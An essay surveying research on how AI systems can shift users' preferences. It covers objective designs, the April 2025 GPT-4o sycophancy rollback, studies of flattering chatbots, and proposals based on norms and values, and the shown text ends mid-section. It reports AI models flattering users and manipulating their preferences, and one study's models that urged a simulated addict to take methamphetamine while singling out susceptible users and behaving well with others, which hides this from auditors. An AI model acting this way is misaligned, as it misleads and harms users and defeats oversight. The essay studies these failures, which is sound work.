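A person in one cognitive state can judge what happens to her in another. Sober people, for instance, have views about what their friends should let them do when drunk. An ordinary model with a single reward function can't represent disagreements between a person's views in different states.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its score under one cognitive state θ is the sum of the ratings that R_θ gives to every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. A cognitive state is reachable if some policy has a chance of bringing it about. If one policy has the highest expected score under every reachable state, the system should presumably follow it. If no policy does, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which state's ratings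 count.

In their model, Carroll and colleagues count more things as preference changes than most people would. One example is someone who refuses breakfast because she has just eaten, though her tastes are the same. Another is someone who learns that a restaurant has closed, which changes only a belief. They agree that it would be strange to call these changes in what she values, but include them because the techniques developers use to learn preferences can't reliably distinguish them from changes in values.

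### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at +10, while converted Bob rates them at +100 and −100. Each version applies his ratings to both states, so natural Bob wouldn't want the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob would want it even if he stopped being one.

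Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. These are the totals if the system shows him the content at every step, and if it never does:

| Steps | Always, by his initial preferences | Always, by his final preferences | Always, by his preferences at each moment | Never, by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 | +10 |
| 2 | −200 | +200 | 0 | +20 |
| 3 | −300 | +300 | +100 | +30 |
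| 5 | −500 | +500 | +300 | +50 |

If the system follows his initial preferences, it should leave him alone. If it follows his final preferences, it should convert him even if there is only one step, because he will look back on that step as a convert. If it follows his preferences at each moment, it should convert him only if there are three or more steps, because the later steps then outweigh his one objection, which counts as −100.

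The moment-to-moment standard, which many people would defend because Bob is content at every step but the first, assumes that natural Bob's −100 and converted Bob's +100 are on the same scale. If natural Bob knew how the system added them up, he could report −1,000 to protect himself, and converted Bob could respond with +1,000. The model has no rule for where this escalation should stop.

The moment-to-moment standard can even go against a preference that a person holds in every state. In another of the paper's examples, a person has two cognitive states and would rather be left alone in both. In one state she rates everything higher, giving 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. The system keeps influencing her so that she stays in that state and keeps giving 20s, although she doesn't want to be influenced in either state.

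Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana to test the intuition that natural Bob is the one to listen to. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants them, even at times when she will be tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, yet many people would side with the energetic Diana, who exists only because of the nudge, and against the converted Bob. The ratings don't include whatever justifies treating the two cases differently, so a rule based only on ratings must get one of them wrong.

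### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give a system, which two more of their examples help to distinguish. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. In the other, a news service can show clickbait, which gets a higher rating at first but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the service recommends later.

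| Objective | What it counts | Influence it rewards | Where it leads to inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, by the person's preferences at that step | Changes that raise later ratings, such as converting Bob | Derek |
| Final reward | Every step, by her preferences at the end | Any change that makes her look back with approval | A man whom the system could scare into drinking more water |
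| Initial reward | Every step, by her preferences at the start | Keeping a converted Bob converted; making Derek a poet | Bob, if he starts in his natural state |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, by the preferences she would have had without the system | Making Derek a poet; clickbait | Bob and Diana |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | None | Most of the examples |
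| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by her present preferences | Whatever pays off at once, such as clickbait | Bob, while he is in his natural state |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one set of preferences that the developer selects | Whatever those preferences favour, even if it makes her lose them | Bob, if the developer selects his natural preferences |
| ParetoUD | Whether every reachable set of preferences rates the policy at least as high as inaction | Only influence that passes this test | Bob, Derek and Diana |

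Initial reward can fail by giving a system a reason to change someone's preferences, even though it ignores all later preferences. Derek's initial preferences favour a life that will change him, so the system pushes him into it and keeps him there while he rates it at −10 a step. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest by chance, the same objective makes the system convert him back.

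Developers already use training methods that resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because a rater judges the reply after reading all of it. A reply that flatters or persuades her as she reads can therefore earn a better score. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these comparisons need simplifying assumptions, for instance that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from the situation. Real ratings come from many people in different moods, so a model trained on them follows a compromise between their judgments that nobody designed.

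The researchers propose ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. Of the policies that pass its test, the system picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. In their best example, Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad of either choice after making it, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The nurse could be in the same position if both employers are about to withdraw their offers. By any ranking she might come to have, losing both jobs is worse than taking one, so her assistant can press her to decide, but the rule gives it no reason to press her towards the hospital.

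The drawback is that a single dissenting version of a person can veto almost anything. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice. The test also requires a clear definition of doing nothing. An assistant can stay silent, but a social feed has to put something at the top of the screen. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

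### Why a shorter planning horizon isn't enough

Because the gains from long-term influence take time to arrive, developers could prevent some of it by training a system to consider only the next few steps. A system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and even if it can convert Bob in one step, doing so gains it nothing within two. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases where the change is permanent, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if the person's average rating per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. This holds however large the initial loss is, because a change that loses 1,000 and then gains 1 per step makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

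But a short horizon also leaves out later harms. A system that counts only the next click favors clickbait, because readers' loss of trust comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. There may be no horizon length that avoids both clickbait and the problem with Bob.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender picked one video at a time by predicting how long the user would keep watching during that session. Suppose a company deploys such a system, records how long people watch, retrains the predictions on those records and repeats. Each round improves the system's choices based on the results of earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process ends with the same behaviour as a system that had planned over the whole session from the start. Real platforms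 change too much for the result to hold exactly, but a system that picks one video at a time may still have long-term influence on users.

### Telling legitimate change from manipulation

A developer who doesn't want to forbid all influence needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. One possible test is whether the person agrees to the change beforehand. This protects Bob, but it would also let an assistant push Derek into a life he will hate, and it rules out changes that people need but don't yet want. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot needed his prior agreement to challenge those patterns, it could only encourage them.

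Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have suggested that nudging someone is legitimate if it leaves her better off in her own judgement afterwards. Charlie's therapy could pass this test, and Bob's conversion does, because converted Bob is delighted with it. Pettigrew pointed out in 2022 that a nudge may produce the very preferences that lead the person to approve of it, and proposed that she should agree to it both before and after the nudge.

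This stricter test excludes Bob's conversion, but it also excludes Diana's nudge, which she doesn't want while she is tired. It can also be too permissive if a system applies it one step at a time. A feed could lead Bob from mild doubts about a vaccine to a belief in a secret world government in twenty stages, each small enough for him to accept both before and after it, even though the final belief would have horrified him at the start. Comparing only his first and last views would exclude this change, but it would also exclude the changes of people who slowly and sensibly abandon the religion or politics they grew up with.

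Another approach is to look at how the change happens. We usually respect a change of mind that comes from evidence and argument, but not one that comes from flattery, fear or repetition. Yet an assistant could give the nurse ten true and relevant reasons to choose the hospital and leave out ten equally good ones for the clinic. It would have manipulated her even though she was responding to reasons throughout. Conversely, a man may come to love opera without hearing any argument for it, because his wife took him every month for years, and few people would say that anything went wrong.

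These counterexamples show that none of the tests defines legitimate change, but the tests are still useful as warnings. If a user rejected a change in advance, and it came about through flattery, her later approval is poor evidence that the assistant served her well. Her approval is stronger evidence if she asked for the change and heard the case against it.

### Governing how preferences develop

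Kanwal and Tran start from the view that a system people use regularly will influence what they want, whatever its designers intend. They would have it aim at a person's well-being over the whole period of use, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** The system shouldn't set her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against each other for long. For example, someone who works longer hours to support her family may end up neglecting it.
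- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, she shouldn't wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences shouldn't grow on average.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

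If the conspiracy theories are false, the limit on factual errors protects Bob. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect him, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences the person has at the end, and by then he would believe the theories.

The implications of their proposal are less clear when no facts are in dispute. The clinic has the higher total if the nurse gives free time more than about 0.55 of the weight. Suppose her weight would stay at 0.6 without the assistant, which keeps telling her, truthfully, what people can do with more money. If the limit lets the assistant move her weight by 0.05, the clinic stays just ahead, at 5.65 to 5.60. If the limit is 0.07, the assistant can move her weight to 0.53, and the hospital wins by 5.76 to 5.59. Whoever sets the limit therefore decides whether the assistant can change her choice, and Kanwal and Tran leave the values of their limits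 open. They also describe one of these limits as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps how far her preferences are from the baseline at each step, so a sudden shift within the cap would be allowed.

Choosing a baseline also requires a standard. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no system. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Adaptive preferences raised the same difficulty. To know when that baseline is inadequate, a designer has to judge which preferences are harmful.

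Their proposal therefore relies on more than preferences. The system should promote well-being, which includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences, so somebody has to define flourishing. The system can't observe well-being and has to estimate it from what the person does and says, which it also influences. Kanwal and Tran say that their five limits are normative choices and not the only correct ones. That candour is a strength of the paper, but the proposal gives a framework for deciding which changes are good without settling which ones are. They present it as a sketch and haven't yet built or tested a system that follows it.

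### Instructions against a later self

An AI assistant will face smaller versions of the young Russian's problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger.

Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often plan to wait for a larger reward, then switch to a smaller one when it is close. Alice probably had such moments in mind when she gave the instruction. If she asks for the burger at 11 p.m. after a long day, the assistant has good reason to hold her to her earlier wish. It could also have asked her at the start how long to hold out. A one-day delay would stop most cravings without binding her permanently.

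If Alice says on several calm mornings that she no longer wants the rule, the assistant should drop it. She still has the health problems and will bear the consequences either way, and her earlier self has no better claim to run her life than she does now. The Russian's case is different because the peasants would lose their land if he changed his mind.

The answer is less clear if the assistant helped to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine that it learned in training to soothe Alice's worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when reassured than when urged to eat well. She then drops the rule and is sincerely happy with her burgers. Before acting on her new instruction, the assistant should tell her what it had played down and suggest that she talk to her doctor. If she still wants the burger after that, her preference is at least less a result of the assistant's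 influence.

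## Checking whether satisfied users were served well

If someone asked Alice whether she was satisfied with her burgers, she would sincerely say yes, but her answer wouldn't show whether the assistant had served her well. Developers can easily collect huge numbers of answers like hers with a thumbs-up button, so they need to know what those answers are evidence of.

### What approval can show

Economists have often treated satisfied preferences as a proxy for welfare, as Julia Li (2026) explains in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks this is sometimes reasonable because preferences can be evidence of what is good for a person, not because satisfying them is what makes her life go well. On his view, they are evidence only when she is well informed and is judging what is good for herself. The nurse's preference is good evidence if she has worked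 shifts in both places and wants the job that will suit her, but not if she has misread the salary.

Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment shows how the evidence can fail even when the nurse has her facts right. If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, your interest in stopping it is sympathy, because you would feel better too. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and would do something to stop it, that is commitment. If the nurse wants to live near her parents because their loneliness upsets her, the clinic is probably good for her as well. If she goes home purely out of duty, an assistant that helped her do so hasn't failed her, but a check that measured only her happiness would count that help as a failure.

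To check whether a user was served well, an evaluator needs to know what she was trying to achieve, for herself or anyone else, and whether her beliefs were true when she approved. The evaluator also needs to know what happened next and whether she still approves after learning of it. A thumbs-up provides none of this information. She usually gives it within minutes, before acting on the advice, and she may be rating its tone.

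### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and then withdrew the update because it flattered people. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

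OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a more specific account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It believes the user ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

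Before the launch, OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

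The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not it gives good advice. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block launches over such problems even when A/B results look good.

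### Approval in real conversations

In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't say how many people acted on bad advice. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of such harm. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

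Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe the forest is degraded scrubland. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her into thinking economic needs should come before nature. Or she might keep her own view but, short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment and submit one that doesn't express that view.

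People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. Claude Opus 4.5 graded that potential in each conversation, from none to severe. A conversation in which the user regularly asked for verdicts such as "tell me if I'm a good person" would count as moderate for value judgements, and one in which the user wrote "I only trust your ethical guidance" would count as severe.

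Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message the assistant wrote may never return to say so.

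Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where a distortion had actually occurred, the share was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their value judgements or actions had been distorted.

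The low approval is partly a result of the method, because the signs of a distorted action often include regret. Someone who has just written "it wasn't me" about a message she sent is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The finding about false beliefs is more informative, because people can't mark an assistant down for an error they haven't noticed. Most of these users went on believing what the assistant had confirmed, sometimes after ending relationships or losing money because of it.

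These findings call for caution because users choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The study also covers only one company's assistant, and the company's model did the grading. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, being off by one level can be a large error. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

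They also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used a standard reward model, trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much, so training on broader criteria may avoid the bias in raw thumbs ratings without protecting users.

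### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments can show how similar people would think and act after a different reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong.

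They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the other two, people imagined being in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. All ratings below use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Effect of a flattering reply | Imagined disputes | Own conflict |
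|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. In one experiment, participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

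The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement, so some of the measured effect may come from participants disliking criticism rather than from flattery. The researchers measured intentions, not what people did afterwards. In the imagined disputes, other people had already judged the participant's side to be wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts. Some participants may have been right, and a model that told them so may have been accurate. An apology might also benefit the other person more than the user. The experiments are good evidence that approval and good judgement can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence that flattery left these users worse off.

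Older work suggests that models trained on such approval could learn to manipulate and deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this behavior in language models trained on feedback from simulated users, who were played by other language models. One model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. An auditor who read conversations with 50 random users would have about a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Filtering out bad replies during training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. The study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but it doesn't establish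 how often that happens, because the models were small by today's standards and real users are less predictable.

### Asking again later

An obvious improvement is to ask people again once they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (2025) applied this idea to training by having raters judge advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, rather than straight after reading it. The model trained on ordinary feedback got higher immediate satisfaction, but the one trained on hindsight feedback got better ratings afterwards, served users' actual interests better and caused less regret. However, a simulation of the nurse's next three years would be much less reliable than one of a simple purchase.

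Real users' approval can fade even when the help was good. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) asked people how likely they were to recommend a chatbot that had helped them set goals. Immediately afterwards, their average rating was 6.83, compared with 4.73 in the control group, a gap of 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the gap was 0.32. The chatbot did help people make progress, as the study's title indicates, but a developer who saw only the falling ratings might have mistaken users' fading enthusiasm for a sign that it hadn't helped.

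Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to a new feature. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over several sessions, and some received replies personalised using a survey or the chatbot's memory of them. Those people rated the chatbot as more competent over time, but so did people whose replies weren't personalised. Without this comparison, a developer might have credited the personalisation for the rise.

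Participants in the same study reported whether they regretted information they had shared or decisions they had made during the study. Neither type of personalisation had a statistically significant effect on regret. This is mildly reassuring, but the estimate for the survey group is compatible with an increase in regret of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. Because a single question covered both privacy and decisions, it may also have missed regret about a particular piece of advice.

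A longer study may also reveal changes in what people want. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. People were generally more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask an AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The effect is small, but disapproval can't explain it because this study did include a neutral condition. Feeling understood accounted for much of the change, while feeling more certain did not.

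Similarly, two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers note that they asked immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted. If it does last, users' later approval will partly reflect a preference the product helped create, which is the problem Bob's conversion raised.

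A developer therefore also needs to look at how people's lives go. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, led by Kirk and Luettgau, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. The title of Luettgau's paper reports that people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### Users who want to be told what to do

Perhaps these users are getting what they want. Sharma and colleagues accept that high approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People regularly defer to doctors, accountants and relatives, often sensibly. Someone tired after a night shift may prefer a decent decision made for her to an excellent one that takes her a week. An assistant would serve her badly if it responded to a question about what to cook by asking her to reflect on her values.

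Outsiders can also be wrong about what is good for a user. When a grader decides that she has handed over too much of her judgement, it applies its own standard of how independent people should be. The Reddit community that judged the posts has its own norms, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that overrode users' approval whenever an expert disagreed could impose its staff's tastes on millions of people.

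This is a good reason not to treat deference as harm, and Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't. But it doesn't explain away the evidence on flattery. People who defer to a doctor want her honest opinion, not a repetition of their own. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only echoing them. They approved of it partly because they thought its judgement was independent, so some of their approval was mistaken by their own standards.

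An assistant can distinguish the two cases fairly easily by asking the nurse at the start whether she wants a recommendation, help thinking it through, or encouragement about a decision she has already made. If she wants encouragement, warm support is good service. If she wants a recommendation, the assistant should give one and tell her the strongest reason against it. A reviewer can later judge the assistant by the kind of help she asked for, which isn't possible from a thumbs-up or an outsider's verdict alone.

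### A procedure for checking

Before the conversation, the developer should ask users what they hope will come of it. The nurse might write that she wants to see her parents every week and not dread going to work. Her first aim may come from commitment and her second is about herself, but the developer can find out whether she achieved them without making that distinction. Because answers depend on wording, it helps to ask both what she wants and what she would regret. She should be able to revise the list later, and the developer should keep both versions and her reason for the change.

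The developer then asks users for a rating right after the conversation and another once some of the consequences are known, and asks whether each listed outcome happened. If people are randomly assigned to the old or new version of the assistant, luck, fading enthusiasm and growing familiarity should affect both groups about equally.

In an invented example, a company gives the old version of a career assistant to 10,000 people and the new version to another 10,000. In each group, 500 people have just lost their jobs.

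| Number of people who | All, old version | All, new version | Lost job, old version | Lost job, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved straight away | 8,000 | 8,620 | 400 | 450 |
| Approved after three months | 7,170 | 7,175 | 330 | 240 |
| Got what they had named | 5,950 | 5,945 | 250 | 150 |

The update is a clear success by immediate ratings, and the later measures for all users suggest that it makes no difference. But slight gains among 9,500 of the users hide a loss among the rest, who had lost their jobs: 100 fewer of them got what they wanted. Perhaps the new version assured them that their old employer had been unfair and that they should hold out for something better. They liked hearing this, so a developer who checked only their immediate ratings would have seen an improvement.

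Developers should ideally choose the groups in advance. These could include users who are vulnerable, dependent on the assistant, emotionally attached to it or inclined to treat it as an authority, since Sharma and colleagues found that distortion was more common among them. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, so a developer has to run a large test or deliberately recruit more of these users. With 1,000 people on each version in the invented example, only 50 on each version would have lost their jobs, and the same 20-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer checks 20 groups and the update affects none of them, the usual 5% standard will still produce about one false alarm on average. The developer therefore needs to confirm an alarming result in a second test with new users, and can hold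 the update back from that group in the meantime.

People who don't answer the later survey can also distort the result. If 300 of the 500 people who lost their jobs reply and 180 of them approve, the approval rate looks like 60%. Depending on what the other 200 think, the true figure could be from 36% to 76%. Those who had a bad experience may have stopped using the assistant, so the developer should try hard to reach at least a random sample of the people who didn't reply.

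Finally, the developer should write down what each pattern would mean before seeing any results.

| Pattern compared with the old version | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises at first, then falls, and fewer people get what they named | People liked the reply but it served them badly | Withhold the update and stop training on those immediate ratings |
| Approval falls at first, then rises, and more people get what they named | The advice was unwelcome but useful | Keep the advice and try to deliver it more kindly |
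| Approval stays high, but fewer people get what they named | They changed their minds, adapted to disappointment or adopted the assistant's view | Interview them and check whether they believe anything false |
| More people get what they named, but later approval falls | They named the wrong things, or achieving them cost too much | Ask what was missing and improve the first question |

These explanations are only starting points, and the third pattern is the hardest to judge. If the nurse no longer sees her parents every week and says she is happy with that, she may have learned that they prefer their independence, or the assistant may have spent three months talking her out of caring. The developer can review what the assistant told her, check whether it was true, and ask her whether she heard the case for staying close to her parents.

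The company should also set a limit in advance. For example, it could withhold any update that reduces the share of people getting what they named by more than five percentage points in any chosen group, if a second test confirms the drop. OpenAI had no such rule for flattery in April 2025, so it had to weigh its testers' doubts when it already had encouraging numbers from users.

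## Choosing a target other than preferences

Users who name the outcomes they want in advance are still stating preferences, just earlier. Some researchers and companies want assistants to aim at something else, such as norms for good assistance, people's values or their wellbeing.

To compare these proposals, suppose that last month the nurse planned to run before work three times a week and stop drinking on weekdays, and asked the assistant to remind her. Now she writes, "Help me drop the plan." No doctor prescribed it, and her health is reasonable. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences has to choose between last month's and today's. If it follows the latest one, it deletes the reminders.

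| Target | What it asks of people | How it is specified | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based norms | Agreement on how an assistant should behave | Rules for each kind of system, which the people affected negotiate | People disagree, or their judgements shift |
| Structured values | An account of what they pay attention to when a choice matters | Records of values, the situations they suit and how they relate | The interview shapes the answer |
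| Written standards | Trust in whoever writes them | A document that developers use in training | The words need interpretation, and the model may not follow them |
| Wellbeing | Reports or measurements of how their lives are going | A theory of a good life and a way to measure it | The system overrides what people want |
| Opportunity | Only their choices | A rule that favours larger sets of options | It gives little advice |

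### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should meet the standards that fit its role. They think much of today's training already works this way. A rater who says which of two replies follows the instructions better is judging them against a standard, as a driving examiner does, rather than saying which she would like to receive. She could approve a reply that bored her. Her ratings help the model learn the standard, so describing the training as alignment with her preferences is misleading.

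They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another. For a general assistant, they suggest broader norms:

- It admits that it is unsure what a person wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make an informed one without pretending to know which option is best.
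- It pays attention to the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

For the nurse's plan, these norms favour a short conversation. The assistant could ask whether she wants to drop everything or only the early runs, remind her why she started, and then do as she asks. The norm about values is the hardest to apply. If she made the plan to have more energy for her parents, that reason might take priority over a message she typed at 6 a.m. in the rain, but the norm doesn't specify when it should.

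Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate its norms, and they don't offer a final list themselves. They distinguish negotiation from adding up preferences. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. A majority vote would allow it, but a negotiation might give copyright holders a veto. With health plans, an insurer might want the assistant to press its customers to keep exercising. Users could reasonably reject that, because they would assume the advice was for their own benefit. Doctors might ask for an exception for plans they prescribed, so that the assistant would at least explain the risks of stopping.

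People may not agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it is easier to agree on some norms than on how to rank every possible outcome. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people who disagree can each use a different one. Developers could also follow the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But somebody would have to specify the conditions of that imaginary negotiation, a difficulty that informed preferences also face.

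The judgements behind norms shift too. Raters in the PluriHarms dataset were judging harm, which is a standard rather than a personal taste, and their scores still changed with the wording. Replacing preferences with norms can make this problem more manageable, though it doesn't remove it. If a developer needs people's views on a few dozen norms instead of many thousands of replies, it is practical to present each norm in several wordings, weeks apart, with the arguments on both sides.

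### Structured accounts of value

Edelman and colleagues want to record more of what people care about than a ranking can capture. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A ranking also leaves out her reasons. She may look after her health so she can be there for her children, and a system with this information could better predict what she would want in situations nobody had asked her about.

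They are just as critical of principles in ordinary language. Suppose a developer instructs a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving them would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't specify which response the model should choose. If something goes wrong and the developer adds "but be safe", the developer can't predict how the new instruction will interact with the old one, and the model may start refusing all medical questions.

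Their alternative, which they call thick models of value, sets rules for what can count as a value or norm but leaves people to decide which ones to hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without deciding what they say. A designer can combine several kinds of rule:

- **Subject.** A value has to be part of living well, so acquiring wealth as a means to something else doesn't count.
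- **Practice.** A norm has to be one that a community really accepts or uses to cooperate.
- **Fitness.** A value has to hold up across many people and situations, as honesty tends to.
- **Improvement.** A new value has to correct or complete an old one. Respect for the other person, for example, can explain when honesty should give way to tact.

In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant that she is interested in healthy living. The assistant asks what she cares about, which may be vitality and joy in physical activity, instead of simply optimising her test results. It would ask the nurse what her plan was for. If she wanted to feel livelier and the dawn runs exhaust her, dropping them serves the value that made her start, but if she wanted to show herself that she could keep a resolution, giving up after a month is harder to reconcile with her reason.

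The rules can also exclude things people want help with. The nurse may simply want to fit into a dress for a friend's wedding, and a rule against mere means to an end would discard that goal. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They leave open whether values collected this way can reliably guide an assistant in ways users would endorse.

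The term "values" may also be no clearer than "preferences". *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug* defends the term as a deliberately vague placeholder for something nobody yet understands well. A commenter in the same discussion objects that knowing human minds can want chocolate cake doesn't tell us how important cake is compared with avoiding disease. A list of the nurse's values would have the same gap unless it also recorded how they relate to each other.

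### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to record those relations. All three also worked on the proposal for thick models of value, so the proposal's favourable account of their method isn't an independent assessment.

They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check whether it is open and whether it has the intimacy she wants. Only the intimacy reflects a value, because it is part of what she cares about in the friendship. Their method then works as follows:

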